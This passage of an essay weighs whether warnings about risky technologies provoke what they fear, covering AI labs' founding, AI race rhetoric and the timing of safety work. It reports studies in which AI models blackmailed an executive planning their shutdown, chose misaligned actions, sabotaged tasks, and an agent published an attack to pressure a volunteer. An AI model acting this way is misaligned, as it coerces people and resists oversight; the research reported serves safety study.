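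In the late 1990s, American officials repeatedly warned in public that terrorists might use biological weapons. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they would be to produce. Al-Qaeda then started a small programme. As far as anyone knows, it did not produce a usable weapon before the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

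Al-Qaeda would probably have taken an interest somewhat later without the warnings, if at all. It had already looked for nuclear material, and a Japanese sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 had made news worldwide. The letter is still unusually direct evidence, because people who get a dangerous idea from a warning seldom write down where they got it. It supports Friederich's worry that publicising a risk may give hostile people ideas. But concern about the same risk led the American government to stockpile medicines, which could have saved many lives in an attack, so it is hard to say whether the warnings did more harm than good.

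The officials wanted Congress and the public to take precautions, and to some extent they did. The slope of f was negative for that audience but positive for the few people who wanted such a weapon.

### Ozone and the year 2000

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and production of CFCs has almost ended.

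The chemistry of ozone depletion is well understood, so we have a fairly good idea of what would have happened without the warnings about CFCs. NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Instead, the ozone layer is slowly recovering, and few other warnings can be so clearly credited with preventing what they described.

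The year-2000 computer fault is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so many machines would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers began warning about this decades in advance, and in the 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their software. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, as Jonas would have expected.

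Some of the money spent on fixing the year 2000 bug was probably wasted, since countries that did much less also had few problems. But those countries often used software that foreign companies had already repaired, and they relied less on computers. Some of the faults that engineers missed were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. Without the repairs, there would probably have been thousands of failures like this and many problems with bills, wages and deliveries, but not the collapse of civilisation that some people predicted.

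### Why some warnings prevent and others provoke

Rivalry is the most obvious difference between these cases. A country that feared a German bomb could protect itself by building one first, and a government that feared Russia would grow stronger could try to defeat it before then. Al-Qaeda wanted an advantage over a far more powerful enemy. But no one could gain an advantage over a rival from a thinner ozone layer or a broken payroll system.

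Yet some people did gain an advantage by responding to the ozone warning. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. So a response can give someone an edge over rivals and still be safe, unless the edge comes from creating the danger they were warned about or another like it.

People may fail to prevent a danger even when nobody wants it. A company that repaired its computers got most of the benefit itself, so it didn't need an agreement with anyone else. But each country that gave up CFCs bore the cost while everyone shared the ozone, so every country had a reason to let others go first. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it, and rich countries later agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change. Affordable substitutes made all of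 this much easier. No country gains an advantage from global warming itself, but warnings about it have achieved less, partly because people had built much more of their economy on fossil fuels than on CFCs.

Rivals can also respond to fear by holding back. In 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following year, they set up a direct line between their governments and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They remained enemies and continued to build bombs, but neither could make itself safe by starting a war, because the other could have struck back. German generals in 1914, by contrast, thought they could win if they went first.

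These few famous cases can't establish a rule, especially since people tend to forget warnings that were ignored or that quietly prevented something. But they are a reason to ask, before issuing a warning, how a frightened rival would respond to it. Someone who warns that a technology will give its owner power over everyone else is also advertising it to anyone who wants that power. Showing that the technology would also endanger its owner gives rivals a reason to hold back. Many warnings about AI contain both messages.

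## Whether warnings about AI helped to bring on what they feared

People who warn about AI mostly want to slow it down or make it safer, but a warning can have the opposite effect. Someone who hears that AI will transform the world may decide to build it. A government that hears that the first country to build it will dominate the rest may try to build it first. And because language models learn from what people have written, a model may learn to misbehave from texts predicting that AI will misbehave.

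### How worried people came to found AI companies

In 2001 Yudkowsky, who now argues that AI will probably kill everyone, started a mailing list whose topics included how to speed up the arrival of self-improving AI. Five years later he co-founded an annual conference on the subject, the Singularity Summit, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. According to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Hassabis went to Thiel's mansion after the conference to ask for money, and Thiel put in $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the following year. Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced him that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

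Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wider audience in 2014. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, recommended the book in a 2015 blog post and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, read drafts of both posts.

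That May, Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit. Like Szilard in 1939, Altman wanted the right people to develop the technology first. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that came out when Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI.

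Musk was already afraid of Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Fortune (2026) reported that in court in April 2026 he traced OpenAI's origins to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", presumably for caring more about humans than about machines. Musk had reasons to tell a good story in court, but the old emails show that his fear was real. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He had insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. So OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of a race, was competing in one within a day of its launch.

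The founders planned some safeguards. In an email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders also heard early objections to their plan to share AI widely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) mocked the plan with a story about a cheap nuclear device that usually blows up half the world if its builder makes a mistake. Elites send instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week the whole world is destroyed. Someone sent Musk the essay, and he forwarded it to the other founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that they would become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. The objection concerned how much they would publish, but none of them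 took it as a reason not to build AI.

(Musk's suit accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, so the verdict doesn't settle what the founders had promised.)

Anthropic began in a similar way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that its founders left OpenAI because they were alarmed at how fast it was moving. Anthropic was thus partly a response to fear of OpenAI, which was itself partly a response to fear of DeepMind. Tallinn put in $25 million and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. In early 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced his own new AI company.

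### Torres's charge and the replies

In the Salon article, Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, writes that no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI than the people who say it could kill us. Torres finds it plausible that without them there would be no race today. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone respectable took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Torres admits that Altman was partly teasing, but The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

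In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. They add that company leaders' motives are no guide to whether AI is dangerous.

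Torres could still be right about the effect even if all of that is true. Yudkowsky's listeners heard that AI would be the most powerful technology ever, and that nobody should build it until they knew how to make it safe. Several of them believed the first part and ignored the second. But Torres is wrong to group the people who told others not to build AI with the people who built it. The charge of inconsistency fits Tallinn, who both warned about AI and invested in it, much better than it fits Soares.

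The builders offer a different defence, that someone was going to build it anyway. Torres thinks this comes from vanity, since many of them believe they are cleverer than everyone else and so ought to be in charge. That may be so, but they could still be right about what others would have done.

### Would similar systems have come anyway?

The argument from computing power in section 3 suggests they would. Much of what made today's AI possible also came from people who weren't worried about superintelligence. Chip makers improved their graphics processors to sell video games. Academics in Toronto used those processors in 2012 to show how well neural networks could recognise images. Google employees invented the transformer while working on translation. Google had the money and staff to continue, so it is hard to believe there would have been no race at all without the warnings.

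Someone has to pay for training before the results are obvious, and people who believe AGI is possible and urgent are the most likely to do so. Suppose the price of computing power halves every two years, and training a certain model takes a fixed amount of it. A company willing to spend ten times as much as any other can train the model nearly seven years before the rest, because the price has to halve about 3.3 times before they can afford it. Seven years is an upper limit in this example, because the other companies' budgets would also grow.

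Sutskever thought in 2016 that ideas mattered more than computing power, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people." If so, bringing those people together may have sped up progress in AI considerably. But most of them would have been working on AI somewhere anyway. One of OpenAI's founding researchers had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and the company was trying to lure another away from Google. OpenAI largely moved talent around, although it may have given those researchers a bolder aim.

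Probably, then, the warnings brought powerful AI forward by a few years at most. They had a larger effect on who is building it.

They also produced most of the early work on making AI safe. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* says that when the charity evaluator first looked into the subject, philanthropists seemed to be paying it little attention. Regulation has followed too. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for convening taskforces on frontier AI and drafting templates for hypothetical risks while neglecting the harm AI already does. If that is fair, the warnings have influenced governments, whether or not in the best direction.

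One way to weigh these effects is to count the years available for safety research before dangerous AI arrives. If the warnings brought AI forward by three years but safety research forward by ten, researchers gained seven years. They lost time if AI came forward by more than the research did. But the early years are worth less than the later ones, because researchers in 2010 had nothing like a modern language model to experiment on. Companies would also have done some of this work without warnings, since they can't sell a product that doesn't do what users ask.

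Safety research can also contribute to general progress in AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to give systems goals that nobody can write down. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the present boom.

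This history is a reason to be careful about whom one warns and how. A conference that presents both the promise and the peril of AI to ambitious engineers and rich investors is close to a recruiting event, though in 2006 hardly anyone else would have come. The lesson matters less now, because the success of the AI companies attracts far more people to the field than any warning could. In 2026 Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that he and other chief executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms.

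### Telling governments that the winner takes everything

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh three things. Let L be what it would lose by coming second, C the cost of racing (in money and in extra risk of an accident), and p the chance that its rival is racing. If racing would reliably save it from coming second, it should race when

p × L > C

If AI is like electricity, which a country can adopt a few years late without disaster, falling behind a racing rival might be twice as bad for a government as racing. The government should then race only if its rival is more likely than not to be racing. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the world for good, falling behind might be 20 times as bad as racing, and a chance above 5% that the rival is racing is enough. The rival can make the same calculation, and once it sees the other side racing, it will be almost certain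 that it faces a race. So people who describe AI as decisive for national power can start a race between two governments that didn't want one.

American fears of losing such a race go back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to Transformer, Altman warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

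The idea became policy under President Biden, whose administration severely restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Some of the people behind that policy came from circles that worry about AI catastrophe, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, important officials came to think that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. These were familiar themes in the warnings about superintelligence, and officials concluded from them that America had to be first.

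President Trump's advisers disagree about whether AGI is near, but they still treat AI development as a race. Lawfare quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Companies have used the race argument too. When California considered a law that would have required safety tests on powerful models, a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law would "let China take the lead on AI." The AI Now Institute describes how other governments have reacted by supporting their own AI industries.

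Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks and governance of AI at Cambridge, calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misdescribes China and could prove self-fulfilling. The article in Transformer, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives some evidence for the first point. China's main AI strategy is about using AI throughout industry and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to explore. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require. Its economic planners compare AI to steam engines and electricity, as if L in the sum above were small.

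This is good evidence about China's published plans, though a government that was racing might not announce it. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. A chip shortage, caused partly by American policy, may also explain why they spend so much less than American companies.

The predicted AI race seems about half real so far, since the United States is behaving as though it were in one and the Chinese government mostly isn't. It is hard to tell how much of the American behaviour comes from race rhetoric. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI improved so much in those years that any defence ministry would have wanted more of it. The evidence that the rhetoric harmed cooperation is more direct, though it comes from a single remark. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese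 participant said that America's new AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The damage may not be permanent, since by spring 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI.

Even a warning meant to prevent a race may encourage one. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, has one ending in which people slow down and AI turns out wonderfully, and another in which they keep racing and lose everything to the machines. The characters who keep racing do so because they think they will otherwise "catastrophically lose to China" (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). A reader in government could conclude that racing is suicidal, or that China is right behind.

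The claim that whoever builds AI first wins permanently is the harmful one here, because it raises L. A warning that AI built in a hurry would escape everyone's control raises C instead. People who warn about AI should drop the claim about winning if it is false. If it is true, governments will probably work it out for themselves, and keeping quiet would only delay them.

### Do language models learn to misbehave from warnings?

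After pretraining, developers train a language model to act as a helpful assistant. In situations that this later training didn't cover, the model may do what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Much of what that text says about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes AIs that lie, seek power and resist being switched off. The model may then behave the same way, which the researcher Alex Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025.

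A test that year provided an example of the idea. Anthropic had 16 leading models each read a company's email and discover that an executive named Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, according to The Next Web (2026), and GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. The scenario was highly artificial. Anthropic said that it had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that they generally preferred ethical methods when they had any.

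Testing whether the texts are to blame requires changing them and keeping everything else the same. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One version got ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a tempting chance to misbehave. The AIs took the chance in one set of documents and declined it in the other.

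The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. They had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held out the rest to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

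| Text the model learned from | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs showed no overall preference for misbehaving. Those stories also made no difference on the held-out questions. The better evidence against warnings is that the rate of misbehaving choices fell from 45% to 31% when the researchers removed discussion of AI from the training text. But the filter also removed killer robots from films and much neutral writing about AI, so the drop can't be attributed specifically to warnings. Stories of good AIs had by far the largest effect.

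Tice and colleagues next trained all four models as assistants in the same way. The benefit of the good stories lasted: with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad stories throughout also ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if its earlier training text described that behaviour. However, when they added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some harm lasted.

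The researchers tested small models on multiple-choice questions and had the resources to train each version only once. They also left out some of the later training that leading companies use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied much more capable models at Anthropic. They concluded that Claude had resorted to blackmail mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered acting on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In one test of sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had become tied to that one character.

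Kutasov and colleagues found that training on thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in those scenarios also explained its reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked at least as well, with a small fraction of the data. The researchers also used fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. In a version of the model that hadn't had the usual safety training, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The gains lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model is rewarded for good answers.

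This shows that good stories help, but it doesn't show that bad ones caused the trouble. Vitamins can help a patient whose illness wasn't caused by a lack of them. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" got its expectations of AI from science fiction, and they didn't test what would happen without it.

The problem also hasn't gone away. Anthropic (2026) tested for misbehaviour in simulations that summer and found more of it in models from several companies. It also described a real case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind.

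Of the three, this is by far the weakest reason not to warn people about AI. Developers choose their models' training data, and they can easily outweigh the gloomy material. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories in which AI behaves well lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points, and adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining still gave most of the benefit. Many of these stories also describe the danger openly. The AI in them considers doing something terrible, explains why it won't, and does the right thing.

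Silence would have had a drawback here too, because the researchers made their test questions from essays, interviews and textbooks about what AI might do wrong, including *AI 2027*. Without those sources, a model would have had less to imitate, but researchers would have had much less to test. A few kinds of writing may still deserve more care, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, an example given by Tice and colleagues. These could help a model detect when it is being monitored. Developers can filter them out of the training text while people remain free to read them.

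## Acting early, acting late or saving resources for later

People who warned about superintelligence in 2006 were early enough to reach the future founders of AI companies, but too early to know what a modern language model would be like. People who start now know far more but will find it much harder to change what those companies do. So anyone with leverage over a transition also has to decide when to use it. In the urn example in section 5, adding a ball had the most effect at the start, but whoever added it already knew which colour they wanted. People facing a real transition often don't learn which outcome they want until later.

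### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what the harms will be and be able to change the technology, but they can seldom do both at once. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

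Collingridge's example was the car, according to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. The pollution is now well known, but cars are harder to change because the many things that depend on them would have to change too.

Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this means governments should keep several technologies available instead of relying on one, and should prefer many small units to a few enormous ones. If they don't know what it would cost to undo a decision, they should choose the option with low fixed costs.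 An electricity company that builds ten small power stations one at a time may pay more per unit of power than one that builds a single giant station, but it can stop after the third if demand falls.

Croy objects that this advice needs the foresight Collingridge thought we lack. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and we can't tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy therefore recommends only that some of the technologies under development be easy to correct. That limit is fair, but we can often tell that a step is irreversible without knowing what might go wrong. For example, a developer can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but can't take the model back after publishing its full contents.

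Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than Collingridge thought. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. Chemists already know what a new engine's exhaust will do, even if the engine is unlike any earlier one. Engineers couldn't calculate the risk of disaster from nuclear power and airliners very well, but they built in several layers of protection because there were few operators and nearly everyone wanted strict precautions.

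The article finds that risks are harder to manage when the harm works in a newly discovered way, when it depends on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers many different capabilities, as "AI" does. In these cases, people struggle to foresee the harm and to write a rule that covers the dangerous uses without covering everything else. Correctable decisions would help most here, but Collingridge thought competition made them harder to achieve, because rivals concentrate on improving one design and stop exploring others. People also cannot correct a decision after it has locked in the future, so his advice to keep decisions correctable is also a reason to avoid lock-in.

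### What to do early and what to leave until later

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in a 2014 essay when work on a future risk does the most good. The main reason he gave for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers build another kind, that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that better tools would have made the work much easier later.

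Other work is worth more if people do it early. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it gains more from finding out now than in ten years. Someone who learns a useful skill early has longer to use it. Money and supporters can also multiply. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the movement had reached most of those likely to join. Some research also has to happen in a fixed order, so hiring more people at the last minute won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered.

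He guessed that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He saw some exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes a subject respectable enough for academics to join in.

When Ord was writing, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended about a decade of work on growth and direction, followed by more research on specific risks. That decade is over, and most forecasters now expect such AI sooner, so by his reasoning specific research should now get a larger share. Some of the early research was also more useful than his guess would suggest, such as the 2017 method of training AI on human judgements, although that method also helped make ChatGPT possible.

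After writing the essay, Ord accepted another argument for early work, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) argues that we don't know when a risk will arrive, that each extra worker adds less than the one before, and that more people will work on the problem in future. If the danger comes early, few people will have prepared for it, so one more would make a large difference.

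Suppose there is a 5% chance that dangerous AI comes early, when ten people have worked on it, and a 95% chance that it comes late, when a thousand have. If an extra person's contribution is worth one divided by the number of people already working, preparing for the early case is worth 0.05/10, or 0.005, and preparing for the late case 0.95/1,000, or about 0.001. The extra person should therefore prepare for the early case, even though it is far less likely. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015 that people were underinvesting in the early case.

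### Is this the most influential time?

People who care about the distant future can also invest their money and leave it to later generations. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that money growing at 5% a year above inflation becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than that, the money's share of the economy also becomes seven times as large. So spending the money now requires a good reason.

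One possible reason to act now is that this is an unusually good time to do so. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill defines how influential a time is as the expected good a person could do by spending a unit of resources then, not counting any good from investing it. He argues that we are probably not among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

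MacAskill thinks each of us should begin, before looking at any evidence, by treating ourselves as a random member of the human race. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the most influential million is 1 in 100 million. To raise it to 1 in 10, we would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million, meaning that it is 10 million times as likely if we are among that million as if we are not. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 (meaning that a treatment with no effect would produce a result at least this striking one time in 20) has a Bayes factor of only about 3. The evidence would therefore have to be about 3 million times as strong as the trial, and MacAskill thinks informal arguments about AI and extinction are far weaker than that.

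This is more feasible than it sounds, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials, each with a factor of 3, would give a combined factor of about 14 million. Ordinary observations can be even stronger evidence. MacAskill himself notes that when we look at a shuffled pack of cards, we rightly believe it is in the order we see, though that order was extremely unlikely beforehand.

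He answers that the claim that our own time is uniquely important is more like finding a supposedly shuffled pack of cards in perfect order, where the obvious explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Here, the obvious explanation is that people overrate their own time. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". If people in unimportant times reach such conclusions one time in ten, our reaching one has a Bayes factor of at most 10.

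But the case for our own time also rests on two facts that MacAskill accepts, that humanity still lives on one planet and that its economy is growing extraordinarily fast. If growth continued at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy 10¹⁹ times the size of today's, so growth has to slow. He says that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential period is one of rapid growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. This simple argument puts the probability far above where it started. But it doesn't show that this century matters more than the next few, which someone deciding whether to save resources needs to know.

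MacAskill also argues by induction that we should expect our descendants to be more influential than we are, because growing knowledge and moral understanding have made people more influential over time. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches, thought slavery natural, and couldn't have done anything about an asteroid or a supervolcano. We would rather such a person had left their money to us than spent it on their own idea of improving the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the theory of nuclear winter.

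### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) answers that MacAskill has changed the claim. Parfit thought this period was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity survives and becomes enormous, so if we knew this version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous. If N is the number of people in millions, the starting probability of being among the most influential million is then the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than one divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, each has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the most influential million, so the overall chance is at least 1 in 77,000. By comparison, MacAskill's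 figure is one in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are to come.

We can also consider the whole generation instead of one person. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last. If it is the last, it includes the most influential people from now on, so the chance that it includes them is at least 10%. But a 10% risk of extinction needs its own evidence, and the risk could be high without anyone being able to reduce it.

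Mogensen also finds the inductive argument weak. It assumes that we are more influential than everyone before us, which by MacAskill's own reasoning we should initially think unlikely. MacAskill also says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, so he makes a better case that we differ from the past than that influence has risen steadily.

He also questions the definition. People in 1600 affected everything that came later, including us, so they can only count as less influential if we leave out what they achieved through their successors. MacAskill does this by excluding investment, in which he includes spending time to recruit more altruists. But he seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and it isn't clear why the two should differ. If investment meant anything done for the sake of the distant future, people who care mainly about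 the distant future would always be investing, and they would have no choice to make between investing and spending directly.

Even with a clear definition, a rise in the value of direct spending wouldn't show that we should save, because the value of investing may have risen just as fast. Mogensen's objections show that a low starting probability and a rising trend can't settle whether to spend now, though they don't show that we live at the hinge of history. MacAskill's own later estimate also makes our time look unusual. In 2025, he expected about a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century (see section 5).

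### When saving is worth it

We can compare spending and saving more directly. Suppose resources grow by a factor G while their owner waits, each unit does k times as much good then as it would now, and c is the chance that by then it is too late to help. Saving is better if

G × k × (1 − c) > 1

If a unit does as much good later as now, k is 1. The table shows how large c can be before waiting does less good than spending now. The 5% growth rate is MacAskill's figure for invested money. A movement that recruits people might grow faster, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year.

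| Length of wait | Highest chance of being too late, with 5% growth | Highest chance of being too late, with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 25% |
| 10 years | 39% | 61% |
| 30 years | 77% | 94% |

Saving for 200 years at 5% growth does more good than spending now, even if there is a 99.9% chance of being too late. MacAskill's case for investing is therefore strong if the transition is centuries away, but much weaker if only a few years may be left. Waiting can also allow knowledge to improve. If people in ten years will understand the problem well enough to do twice as much good with each unit of resources (k = 2), waiting ten years at 5% growth is worthwhile unless the chance of being too late exceeds 69%.

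Funders can also spend some of their money now and invest the rest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly they should spend to improve the chance that AGI goes well. It tentatively recommends spending at least 5% of capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of at most 3% at the time. Even at 35%, most of the money would still be invested after the first year.

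### Early and late dates for AI

In the Forethought note, MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that people would not necessarily have more leverage over AI if it arrived soon, even though fewer others would have had time to prepare. They compare three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research without human help: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

MacAskill and Taylor separate two kinds of work. One reduces the risk of a takeover by AI, and its value is

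reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

The other tries to improve the future that people will have if they avoid a takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is

improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, they each multiplied the probabilities that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that people then reflect and bargain well. A score of 1 would mean all four were certain.

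| Date of fully automated AI research | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.)

Taylor and MacAskill rate 2027 below 2035 mainly because very fast progress would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower because China would be more likely to lead by then, and they expect power to be more concentrated if it does. Preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than preventing one in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, or 54% more on MacAskill's. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

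Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. If AI comes in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and funders will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. Funders may have more leverage if AI comes around 2035, since new organisations will have had time to grow. They may also be able to fund safety research by AI systems, a workforce they could expand much faster than a human one.

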